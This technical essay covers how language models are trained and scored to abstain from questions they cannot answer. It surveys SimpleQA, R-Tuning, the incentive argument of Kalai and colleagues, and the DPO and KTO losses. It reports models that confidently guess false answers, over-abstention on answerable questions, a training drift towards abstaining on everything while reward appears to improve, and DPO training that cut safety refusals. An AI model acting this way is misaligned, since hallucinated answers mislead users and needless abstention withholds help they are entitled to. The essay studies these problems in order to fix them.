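# Training language models to abstain with preference pairs and good-or-bad labels

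## What abstention is and how models are trained and tested for it

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. When given a factual question, a model usually produces an answer whether or not it learned the fact, and its wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones. A model abstains when it declines to answer because it lacks the relevant knowledge or cannot determine the answer.

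*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions written to be hard for GPT-4. Its grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. In the paper's example, a model is asked which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The reply is correct if it names Wout Weghorst, incorrect if it names someone else, such as Virgil van Dijk, and not attempted if it is "I don't know".

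Accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, does not distinguish wrong answers from unattempted questions. Ranking two OpenAI models from 2024 by accuracy on SimpleQA puts GPT-4o-mini slightly ahead of o1-mini, at 8.6% to 8.1%. But GPT-4o-mini gave a wrong answer to 90.5% of the questions and o1-mini to 63.4%, because o1-mini left 28.5% unattempted and GPT-4o-mini only 0.9%.

Papers differ on what counts as an abstention. SimpleQA marks a hedged wrong answer, such as "van Dijk, but I am not sure", as incorrect. The judge instructions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) are more lenient and could count the same reply as an abstention if it expresses doubt clearly enough. The "not attempted" grade is also broader than abstention. In *Cortex* (2026), which still uses the three grades, it includes replies too vague to make any claim.

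### Abstention, refusal and truthfulness

An assistant asked for the phone number of an invented person should decline because there is no number to give. If the person is a real private individual, it should decline because sharing the number could do harm. The first reply is an abstention and the second is a refusal, though their wording may be identical. Papers often use one term for both. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses "abstention", and many other papers use "refusal".

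*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal activations of six models on 213 sets of matched prompts like the phone-number pair, each with answerable versions as controls. The shift from "answer" to "decline" pointed in a similar direction for both kinds of refusal (cosine similarity 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer of closest agreement, where 1 means identical). But a classifier trained on the safety cases sorted the knowledge cases with 80% to 86% accuracy, while one trained on the knowledge cases reached only 58% to 63% on the safety cases, not far above chance. Models that learned safety refusal before abstention lost general ability, and the reverse order largely preserved it. So the two behaviours are related, but a gain in one is poor evidence of a gain in the other.

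Truthfulness also differs from accuracy. A model that abstained on everything would assert nothing false but would have an accuracy of zero. TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) tests whether models repeat falsehoods that many people believe, so a wrong answer may be a myth the model learned from its training text rather than a guess. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) preferred TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions from 2017, on the assumption that a wrong answer to ordinary trivia is more likely made up than learned. The assumption is reasonable, but nobody can check it for each question. Wei and colleagues had also called TriviaQA saturated by 2024.

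### How training shapes the reply

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Nearly all of its factual knowledge comes from this stage. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) follows: developers collect prompts with target responses and train the model to imitate the targets. The loss is the average, over the tokens of the target, of

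−log P(token | everything before it),

so training raises the probability of the target text and does nothing else directly.

Training on target responses can teach a model to guess. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a target response teaches a way of answering and also requires particular facts. If the model didn't learn those facts in pretraining, it learns to produce plausible claims without them. For example, training a model that has never heard of Weghorst on the reply "Wout Weghorst" teaches it a little about Weghorst and a little about answering when it doesn't know.

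Learning from human feedback usually comes next. People judge a model's responses, and training makes the kind they like more probable. In the classic version, a separate reward model learns to predict these judgements and scores new responses. The language model is then trained to produce responses that score higher. The training objective also penalizes it for drifting away from the reference model, which is a frozen copy of the starting model.

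The judgements can take two forms. A preference pair holds two responses to one prompt, with one marked as better, such as "I don't know" above "Virgil van Dijk". Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a loss for training on such pairs without a separate reward model. A binary label marks a single response as desirable or undesirable, and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) is a loss for training on those labels. For abstention, the label must depend on what the model knows as well as on the words of the response. Yang and colleagues assign a value of 1 to a correct answer to a question whose answer the model knows, 1 to "I don't know" on a question whose answer it does not know, and 0 to anything else.

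Either kind of data can be offline (a fixed set of responses that developers collect before training) or on-policy (responses that the model produces as it trains). On-policy data is attractive for teaching abstention because when a model should abstain depends on which questions it can answer correctly, and training can change that.

### Estimating what a model knows

All of this requires a way to tell which questions a model can answer correctly. The usual method, which is crude but workable, is to ask each question several times with some randomness in the output and count the correct answers. Yang and colleagues drew ten answers per question and called the fraction correct the expected accuracy. Their simplest scheme treated a question as known if at least one of the ten answers was correct.

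The number of samples greatly affects which questions are marked as unknown. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, the question would be marked as unknown four times in ten with one sample, but only about once in a hundred with five, because all five would have to be wrong. Repeated sampling also gives evidence of correctness. When Wei and colleagues asked models the same questions 100 times, answers that came up more often were more often right.

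How answers are checked matters as much. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) sampled five answers per question and compared three ways of matching them to the reference answer. On SciQ, a set of science questions, exact text matching found no correct answer for 40% of the questions. With a second language model as judge, the figure was 14%, so most of the apparent failures were only differences in wording.

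Even careful sampling can miss answers that a model has stored. In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models. For 56% of the questions, every answer was wrong. They then added the true answer to the list and ranked the candidates with a simple classifier that used the model's internal activations. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer first even though it was not among the model's 1,000 answers. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) reports a wider gap using a looser measure. On questions from DBpedia, a database of facts drawn from Wikipedia, Llama 3 8B had the right answer as its top choice 17.2% of the time and among its top five 57.9% of the time. A place in the top five is weak evidence of knowledge, since the model may be unable to pick out the right answer.

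The sampling estimate is arguably the right one for deciding when to abstain anyway, because a user gets no benefit from an answer the model never produces. The estimate is less reliable when developers have no reference answers and rely on agreement among the samples, because a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times will look certain.

### Coverage, selective risk and over-abstention

Suppose a model answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 60 right. After developers train it to abstain, they ask it the same questions again. The numbers below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

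| Before training | Now right | Now wrong | Now "I don't know" | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Right | 52 | 0 | 8 | 60 |
| Wrong | 0 | 13 | 27 | 40 |
| All questions | 52 | 13 | 35 | 100 |

Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers, here 65 of 100, or 65%. Selective risk is the share of given answers that are wrong, here 13 of 65, or 20%, down from 40%. Over-abstention means declining questions that the model could have answered correctly, here 8 of 60, or about 13%. Accuracy has dropped from 60% to 52%, so the training would look like a failure on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy. Whether the training failed depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. That penalty determines the answer threshold, which is the probability of being right above which answering scores better than abstaining.

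Papers differ in what they call these measures and in which questions they count in the denominator. In the survey by Wen and colleagues, "abstention rate" is the share of all questions that the model declines, which is 35% in the table. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), it is the share declined among questions that call for abstention, which would be 27 of 40, or 67.5%. Yang and colleagues call almost the same quantity as this second one the "prudence score".

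None of these figures means much alone, because a model can lower its selective risk by answering only the easiest questions. For example, Becker and colleagues' method, Recall Rewrite, deletes from the SFT targets every claim that the base model cannot reliably recall. They asked the trained models for biographies of 500 people and scored the share of claims that the evidence supported. The average score rose from 34.1 with ordinary SFT to 76.4. But the score counts an abstention as fully supported, and the new model abstained on 252 of the 500 people, compared with 4 under ordinary SFT. Among the claims it did make, the supported share rose from 36.0% to 56.2%, a solid but much smaller gain, and the total number of supported claims fell by half. Becker and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the new model abstained almost entirely on people about whom ordinary SFT had produced false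 claims.

### Supervised methods and what they leave open

Early work on training models to abstain used SFT alone. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer each training question once and split the questions by whether the answer matched the reference. In the main version, the training target is the correct answer followed by "I am sure" or "I am unsure". Later papers, including *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), describe R-Tuning with "I don't know" as the whole target for unknown questions, which is closer to a variant in the *R-Tuning* appendix.

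R-Tuned models declined to answer 87% to 99% of the questions in three sets of unanswerable ones, compared with at most 35% for models given ordinary fine-tuning. Such questions are often recognizable by a false premise or a made-up concept, so the result is weaker evidence about whether a model can tell which real facts it doesn't know. Zhang and colleagues also called abstention a "meta-skill" that carries over to new tasks, but Wen and colleagues cite contrary findings by Feng and colleagues, who found that abstention tuning transferred poorly across domains and models.

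*Alignment for Honesty* sampled ten answers per question instead of one and changed the target for unknown questions to an apology for not being able to answer. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 Chat 13B on 8,000 TriviaQA questions. Their most cautious scheme made a training example from each of the ten samples, keeping correct answers and replacing wrong ones with the apology. On TriviaQA, the resulting model declined 67.7% of the questions it could not answer and 15.9% of those it could. On questions from another dataset, the first rate was similar, at 64.7%, but the second rose to 24.4%.

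A recent refinement, *What Models Know, How Well They Know It*, gives each training example a weight that grows with the model's estimated knowledge. With five samples, of which a fraction *k* is correct, the weight is

w = (5k + 1) / 6,

so a question that the model always gets right counts six times as much as one that it never does. Where all five samples fail, the target is the correct answer followed by a special "I don't know" token. On Llama 3.2 3B this cut the share of correct answers that the model needlessly flagged from 50.2% under R-Tuning to 11.4% on HaluEval, a general question set, and from 75.3% to 21.6% on medical questions.

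More than half of the improvement remained when all examples had equal weights (the two figures were then 22.3% and 41.8%), presumably because five judged samples label the questions better than one does. The model still writes out its answer before flagging it, so a user who sees the whole reply gets the wrong answer with a warning attached. The variant that replaced the answer altogether did worse.

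The main complaint against SFT as a way to teach abstention is that it causes over-abstention. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) traces this to two conflicts in the training data. First, questions that look nearly alike to the model can have opposite targets, an answer for one and "I don't know" for the other, and the model then abstains on both. Second, the model becomes able to answer some questions during fine-tuning that it could not answer before, but their target is still "I don't know". Better estimates of what the model knows reduce labelling errors, but they do not stop its knowledge from changing during fine-tuning.

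The SFT loss is also limited because each example has only one target. For a model that does not know who scored, "Wout Weghorst" would be the best reply, "I don't know" the next best and "Virgil van Dijk" the worst. A single target cannot express that order or mark the wrong answer as one to avoid. Preference pairs and binary labels can both mark wrong answers this way. Wen and colleagues cite studies in which DPO reduced the over-abstention caused by SFT, though they warn that preference data skewed towards abstaining can bring it back.

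## When declining to answer pays, and how good-or-bad labels express it

How often a model should abstain depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, and most benchmarks have no such penalty. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame this for much of the guessing in current models. By "hallucinations" they mean plausible but false statements. In their opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all of them wrong.

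### Why guessing pays

In the part of their argument about pretraining, Kalai and colleagues compare generating text with the easier task of sorting statements into valid ones and errors. They prove that a pretrained model's error rate when generating text is at least roughly twice its error rate when sorting. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern that helps with sorting, so if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

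Later training could remove these errors by teaching the model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to because developers tune models to do well on tests, and most tests use a binary correctness reward, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If the model has a probability *p* of being right, a guess has an expected score of *p* and an abstention scores 0, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero and no worse when *p* is zero.

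If some response to each question scores 1 and every abstention scores 0, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about which answer is correct. This result doesn't cover tests with unanswerable questions on which the grader counts declining as correct.

For example, suppose two models know the answers to the same 60 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the remaining 40. The second guesses on them and gets 4 right, so it scores 64 to the first model's 60 while making 36 false statements. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that multiple-choice tests make guessing even more attractive, because a model that knows nothing has a one-in-four chance of being right when there are four options.

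Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades each reply from 1 to 10. They think that even on WildBench, "I don't know" could score below a fair reply with made-up claims.

### The answer threshold

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. The expected score from answering is

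p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p − L(1 − p).

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero. Collecting the terms in *p* gives p(1 + L) > L, so the model should answer when

p > L / (1 + L).

With L = 0, the rule is ordinary accuracy and the threshold is 0. With L = 1, the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a correct one, and the threshold is 1/2. With L = 3, it is 3/4. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests products that search documents before answering, uses a penalty of 4, which gives a threshold of 0.8. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, call the formula Chow's threshold, after earlier work on classifiers that can decline to classify an input.

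Some schemes give abstention a positive score. If a correct answer scores 2, an abstention 1 and a wrong answer −1, the model should answer when

2p − (1 − p) > 1,

which simplifies to 3p > 2, or p > 2/3. The point for abstaining isn't a bonus that leaves the rest of the scheme unchanged, since this threshold is higher than the one for L = 1. Subtracting 1 from all three scores gives 1, 0 and −2, which is the earlier rule with L = 2.

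Adding the same number to all three scores, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the threshold. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use this to choose scores that make the threshold easy to read: 1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. The model should then answer when p > τ. At τ = 0.85, a correct answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one scores −0.85.

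### The proposed remedy and the objections to it

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the threshold in the prompt, instructing the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. This is the threshold formula solved for the penalty. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. (For 0.75, the paper lists a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) Some human exams have also deducted marks for wrong answers, including some Indian entrance exams and, formerly, the American SAT.

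Earlier hallucination tests also penalized errors, but most did not tell the model the penalty. Kalai and colleagues object that a hidden penalty leaves no single best model, because a higher penalty favours a more cautious one. If testers state the penalty, one model can adapt to every threshold, and they can check whether it does. Kalai and colleagues also want established benchmarks to state penalties, since adding a few hallucination tests would have little effect while many other tests favour guessing.

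The case for the remedy is mathematical, and Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the work names two causes of hallucination, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and a reward for not abstaining, but does not separate them empirically. The argument therefore shows that guessing is the best policy under the usual scoring, but not how much of the guessing in released models comes from that scoring.

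It is also unclear how much new scoring rules would affect models. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* argues that they would change the training signal only where a benchmark is also used as training data. That is a fair point about the direct effect, but developers who use benchmark scores to choose between model versions would presumably choose differently under the new rules.

Stating the penalty for wrong answers does little for models that developers have already trained to answer everything. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 frontier models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and gets 10% wrong averages −9.1 points per question, while one that always abstains averages zero. This is evidence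 against relying on the prompt alone, an approach that *I-CALM* (2026) explores for models already in use. It is weaker evidence against Kalai and colleagues, who expect models to guess until developers have a reason to train them differently.

A more basic objection is that incentives are irrelevant. OpenAI's summary of the paper for general readers, *why language models hallucinate*, claims that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) replies that a language model has no way to detect when it lacks grounds for a claim. If so, rewarding abstention would only teach it to produce "I don't know" in contexts that resemble its training examples.

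The strong version of this claim is hard to accept, because the sampling results of Wei and colleagues and the activation results of Gekhman and colleagues both indicate that models carry at least some usable information about their own reliability. A weaker version, which Terven and colleagues state themselves, holds up. A scoring rule gives a model an incentive but does not ensure that it has an accurate estimate of its probability of being right. A model that assigns 90% confidence to every answer will answer every question at a threshold of 0.75, however well designed the penalty is.

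Che and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, a model trained on a score that penalises wrong answers drifts towards abstaining on everything. As it does, its average reward rises towards zero, which looks like improvement on a training curve.

### Three outcomes and two labels

A model can answer a factual question correctly, answer it wrongly or decline to answer, but methods such as KTO have only two labels, desirable and undesirable. Correct answers are normally labeled desirable and wrong ones undesirable, so the developer has to decide how to treat "I don't know".

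Take the earlier question about the Dutch player who scored against Argentina. Suppose a model answers it eight times and names Wout Weghorst in three of them and other players in five. Its estimated probability of being right is 3/8, or 0.375. The scoring rules above then give these results:

| Correct / abstain / wrong | Answer threshold | Expected score if it answers | Score if it abstains | Better choice |
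|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 / 0 / 0 | 0 | 0.375 | 0 | Answer |
| 1 / 0 / −1 | 1/2 | −0.25 | 0 | Abstain |
| 2 / 1 / −1 | 2/3 | 0.125 | 1 | Abstain |
| 1 / 0 / −3 | 3/4 | −1.5 | 0 | Abstain |

Answering is better than abstaining here only if the penalty L is below 0.6. Suppose the developer wants binary labels instead and adds one "I don't know" to the eight sampled answers. The developer could label that response in three obvious ways.

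| Labelling scheme | 3 correct answers | 5 wrong answers | "I don't know" | Preference pairs that agree with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention never labelled | Desirable | Undesirable | Left out | Correct over wrong (15) |
| Abstention always undesirable | Desirable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Correct over wrong (15); correct over "I don't know" (3) |
| Abstention desirable below a cut-off of 0.5 | Desirable | Undesirable | Desirable | Correct over wrong (15); "I don't know" over wrong (5) |

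If the developer never labels abstention, the data contain no direct evidence about it. Training makes the five wrong answers less likely, and the probability they lose could shift to "Wout Weghorst", "I don't know" or another wrong player's name. A model that almost never abstained before training is unlikely to start.

If abstention is always labelled undesirable, "I don't know" gets the same label as a wrong answer such as "Virgil van Dijk", and the model learns to avoid both. Only answers are labelled desirable, so the data favour guessing for the same reason that scoring by accuracy does.

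Of the three schemes, only the cut-off scheme can teach a model to abstain on some questions and answer others. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes several earlier studies that sort their training questions in a similar way. The natural cut-off is the answer threshold. For L = 1 the threshold is 0.5 and the Weghorst question falls below it, so "I don't know" is desirable. For L = 0.5 the threshold is 1/3 and the question falls just above it, so "I don't know" is undesirable.

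The three correct answers can also be labeled in more than one way. In the table they stay desirable, so "Wout Weghorst" and "I don't know" have the same label even though the name is plainly the better reply. The value function of Yang and colleagues instead gives even a correct answer 0 if the question counts as unknown. This gives the model a consistent signal to abstain, but it also marks a true statement as a bad reply.

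Neither option is quite right, because the grader labels an answer after seeing it. The answer "Wout Weghorst" is better than an abstention, but the model has only a 3/8 chance of producing that name, and the decision to abstain has to be based on that chance.

### A binary label is not a binary correctness reward

Binary correctness rewards and binary labels are easy to confuse because both have two values. A binary correctness reward always gives an abstention 0, the same as a wrong answer. With binary labels, the developer can mark "I don't know" as desirable, much as Yang and colleagues give it a 1 on questions the model cannot answer.

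The argument of Kalai and colleagues therefore applies to binary correctness rewards, and to binary labels only if the developer always labels abstention as undesirable. Mohamadi and colleagues make the same point about reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, where guessing is never worse than abstaining because the usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Binary labels alone don't make a method such as KTO teach guessing.

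### What the labels lose between 3 of 8 and 0 of 8

Suppose the same model gets another question wrong in all eight samples. With a cut-off of 0.5, "I don't know" is labelled desirable on both questions. But at L = 1, answering the Weghorst question loses 0.25 points on average, while answering the other loses a full point. The labels record that abstaining is better in both cases, but not that the difference is four times as large for the second question.

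This matters if the penalty later changes. At L = 0.5, answering the Weghorst question gains about 0.06 points on average, while answering the other one loses 0.5. A developer who kept only the labels on "I don't know" could not tell which question's label to change. They would need the original counts, new labels and another round of training.

The two labels also differ in reliability. A model that is right 60% of the time, and so should answer at L = 1, would still get three or fewer correct out of eight about 17% of the time, but would get none correct only about once in 1,500 sets of eight. The label for 3 of 8 is therefore much more likely to be a sampling accident, yet the two labels are identical. KTO has separate loss weights for desirable and undesirable examples, but both of these examples are desirable, so they get the same weight.

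The developer can preserve some of the lost information by keeping all the sampled answers. The Weghorst question then contributes three desirable answers and five undesirable ones, and the other question contributes eight undesirable ones. A developer who keeps only one response per question loses these counts too.

Preference pairs can also fail to distinguish a question that the model sometimes answers correctly from one with no correct samples. *DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2025) built pairs for a contest that gave 1 point for a correct answer and took 1 away for a wrong one. The pairs ranked the correct answer above "I don't know" on questions that the system could answer, and "I don't know" above a wrong answer on questions that it could not. For the Weghorst question, a cut-off of 0.5 gives the pair "I don't know" over "Virgil van Dijk", and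 a cut-off of 0.25 gives "Wout Weghorst" over "I don't know". The question with no correct samples gives "I don't know" over a wrong answer at either cut-off, so at 0.5 both questions get the same kind of pair.

A developer could use both pairs on the Weghorst question to rank a correct answer above a withheld one and a withheld one above a wrong one, which binary labels cannot do. This ranking is the same for every positive penalty, whether L is 0.5 or 100, but the answer threshold depends on the distances between the three outcomes' scores. Pairs don't record those distances, so the developer has to set the threshold by choosing which pairs to include and how many.

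Xia and colleagues also describe a ternary reward of *k* for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. Under this reward, the model should answer when its probability of being correct is above 1/(1 + *k*). With *k* = 1, it should abstain on the Weghorst question. With *k* = 2, the threshold falls to 1/3 and it should answer. It should abstain on the question with no correct samples at any value of *k*. The developer does not have to sort the questions in advance, because the average reward over many attempts reflects how often the model is right.

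## How the DPO and KTO losses treat "I don't know"

Preference pairs and binary labels change a model only through the loss that training minimizes. DPO and KTO both compare the model in training, π, with the reference model, π_ref. For a question *x* and a response *y*, π(y|x) is the probability that the model produces that response. Both losses use the implied reward

r(x, y) = log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

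If training doubles the probability of "I don't know", its implied reward is log 2, or about 0.69, and halving the probability gives −0.69. Every implied reward starts at zero because the two models are identical before training.

### The DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023. For a pair with a better response *y_w* and a worse response *y_l*, the loss is

−log σ(β[r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)]).

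The logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 1/2. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability, under a standard model of choice, that a judge would prefer *y_w*. The setting β, often 0.1, controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference model.

Write *u* for β times the gap between the two implied rewards. The derivative of −log σ(u) is −σ(−u), so a step of gradient descent moves the model's parameters in the direction

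β σ(−u) [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)].

Here ∇log π(y|x) is the direction that raises the probability of *y* fastest. The same weight, β σ(−u), multiplies both terms. It starts at β/2, approaches β if the model ranks the pair wrongly by a large gap, and falls towards zero as the gap grows in favour of the preferred response.

### The KTO loss and its origin in prospect theory

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, derived their loss from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value uncertain outcomes. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point and weigh losses more heavily. In the 1992 version, a typical person values a gain of size *g* at g^0.88 and an equal loss at −2.25 × g^0.88, so losing $100 feels 2.25 times as bad as winning $100 feels good.

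KTO replaces money with the implied reward. Ethayarajh and colleagues also replaced the power function with the logistic function, because the exponent made training numerically unstable. The value of a response is

v = λ_D σ(β[r(x, y) − z₀]) if its label is desirable,

v = λ_U σ(β[z₀ − r(x, y)]) if its label is undesirable,

and the loss is the average of λ − v over the data, where λ is whichever weight applies. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much desirable and undesirable examples count, and *z₀* is the reference point. Both weights default to 1, so despite its origin KTO has no built-in loss aversion. In KTO, β controls how quickly the value levels off.

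The slope of σ(t) is σ(t)(1 − σ(t)). A gradient step on a desirable response therefore moves the parameters by

λ_D β σ(t)(1 − σ(t)) ∇log π(y|x), where t = β[r(x, y) − z₀].

For an undesirable response, the step has the opposite sign and uses λ_U. The two losses weight examples quite differently, as these values show (without the factors β and λ):

| *u* for DPO, *t* for a desirable response in KTO | DPO weight | KTO weight |
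|---:|---:|---:|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly. KTO gives the most weight to responses near the reference point and almost none to a desirable response whose probability has fallen very low. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as useful when labels are noisy, since a desirable example with a very negative implied reward may be mislabeled. They warn that KTO can underfit by ignoring examples that are hard but correct, and suggest a lower β and more passes through the data.

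### How KTO estimates the reference point

In theory, *z₀* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model and the reference model on the question. This is the average implied reward of the responses the model itself would produce. It is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise.

Sampling new responses at every step would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate KTO's reference point from the batch, the small group of examples processed together in training. They pair each question with the response from the next example, average the implied rewards of these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with zero. They use the result for every example in the batch and treat it as a constant, so no gradient flows through it.

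In *PIPA*, Wang, Li and Liu (2025) interpret KTO's reference point z₀ statistically. With β = 1, σ(r − z₀) is the probability that a response is good, assuming that bad responses to that question outnumber good ones by a factor of e^z₀. At z₀ = 0, good and bad responses are assumed to be equally common. Wang and colleagues call this assumption heuristic and propose learning the ratio instead.

The assumption fits factual questions poorly. On the Weghorst question, which the model got right three times in eight, the matching value would be log(5/3), or about 0.51. On a question the model gets right nine times in ten, the value would be about −2.2, which KTO cannot represent because its reference point is never negative.

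### A known and an unknown question under both losses

A data set might contain two questions, one asking for the capital of France and the other asking which Dutch player scored against Argentina. The model reliably answers the first correctly, so "Paris" is better than "I don't know". It does not reliably answer the second correctly, so "I don't know" is better than "Virgil van Dijk". DPO uses these comparisons as two preference pairs. KTO uses four labelled responses, with "I don't know" undesirable on the first question and desirable on the second.

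On the first training step, *z₀* and every implied reward are zero, so DPO gives each response a weight of 0.5 and KTO gives each a weight of 0.25. If λ_D = λ_U, the two losses therefore move the parameters in the same direction on this step and differ only after the model has changed.

Suppose the model has begun to abstain on everything. The probabilities below are invented, and β is 1 to make the differences easy to see.

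| Question and response | Before | Now | Implied reward | DPO weight | KTO weight, z₀ = 1.43 | KTO weight, z₀ = 0 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| France: "Paris" (raise) | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.41 | 0.957 | 0.119 | 0.240 |
| France: "I don't know" (lower) | 0.02 | 0.30 | 2.71 | 0.957 | 0.170 | 0.059 |
| Scorer: "I don't know" (raise) | 0.02 | 0.40 | 3.00 | 0.024 | 0.143 | 0.045 |
| Scorer: "Virgil van Dijk" (lower) | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.69 | 0.024 | 0.096 | 0.222 |

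The value of 1.43 comes from a batch of these four examples in which each question is paired with a response meant for the other question or for the same question's other label. Two of the mismatched pairs contain "I don't know", with implied rewards of 2.71 and 3.00. The other two give "Virgil van Dijk" as the capital of France and "Paris" as a footballer. If neither response has changed in probability, their implied rewards are 0 and the average is 5.70/4, or 1.43.

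DPO now gives the France pair 39 times the weight of the scorer pair, so its next training steps mostly restore "Paris" in place of the needless abstention. This is a strength of DPO here, but it depends on the developer having included the France pair. KTO also corrects the France question, but it divides its weight much more evenly between that correction and further training towards abstention on the scorer question.

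If β were 0.1, all the KTO weights in the table would lie between 0.24 and 0.25, so the reference point would hardly matter for short replies. It matters more for long replies, because a reply's implied reward is a sum over its tokens.

### Why a preferred abstention can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two implied rewards. Suppose training on the scorer question lowers the probability of "I don't know" from 0.02 to 0.01 and that of "Virgil van Dijk" from 0.30 to 0.015. With β = 1, the gap grows from 0 to log 10 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.10. Yet the model abstains half as often, and the lost probability of 0.295 moves to other responses. Some could go to "Wout Weghorst", but it could equally go to another wrong answer, such as "Memphis Depay".

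*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists three ways to reduce the DPO loss. Training can raise the probability of the better response and lower that of the worse one, raise both but the better one's more, or lower both but the worse one's more.

KTO is less likely to lower both probabilities because each response has its own weight. In the example where both fall, DPO's shared weight has dropped to 0.09. With a reference point of zero, KTO's weight for raising "I don't know" is still 0.22, while its weight for lowering "Virgil van Dijk" is 0.05. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues write that KTO builds in an increase for preferred responses that DPO does not guarantee. The probability of a preferred response can still fall under KTO, since training on other examples changes the same parameters.

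In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use "likelihood displacement" to mean a fall in the probability of preferred responses while the loss improves. They call the fall benign if the probability moves to equally good responses, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

In their simplest experiments, they trained a model with DPO on one prompt, which contained a statement to accept or reject. Each response was a single token. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while the probabilities of "No" and "Never" rose.

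Razin and colleagues explain this through the vectors that a model uses to represent tokens and text. When two responses have similar vectors, the step that lowers the worse one also lowers the better one. What remains after subtracting one from the other may point towards something unrelated or opposite. For responses of several tokens, they measure similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score,

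CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²,

where H_w and H_l are the sums of the model's internal vectors along the better and worse responses. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the better response.

They tested the prediction by training on subsets of 512 pairs from a general preference data set, chosen at different levels of the CHES score. Ranking the subsets by CHES score exactly matched ranking them by displacement, while ranking them by other measures, such as the number of edits between the two responses, did not.

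In the most serious case, which concerns refusal rather than abstention, Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts, and the share it refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts in their data, both responses were refusals, so the model was learning to prefer one refusal over another. Refusals rose instead when they trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Refusals also rose, but by less, when they added an SFT term to the DPO loss.

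Razin and colleagues did not test abstention, but their results suggest risks for abstention data. A pair that ranks "I don't know" above "I'm not sure" resembles their pairs of two refusals, though developers can easily leave such pairs out. Differences in length are harder to avoid. In pairs with high CHES scores, the worse response was often longer than the better one, as it is when a pair ranks a short "I don't know" above a paragraph of made-up claims.

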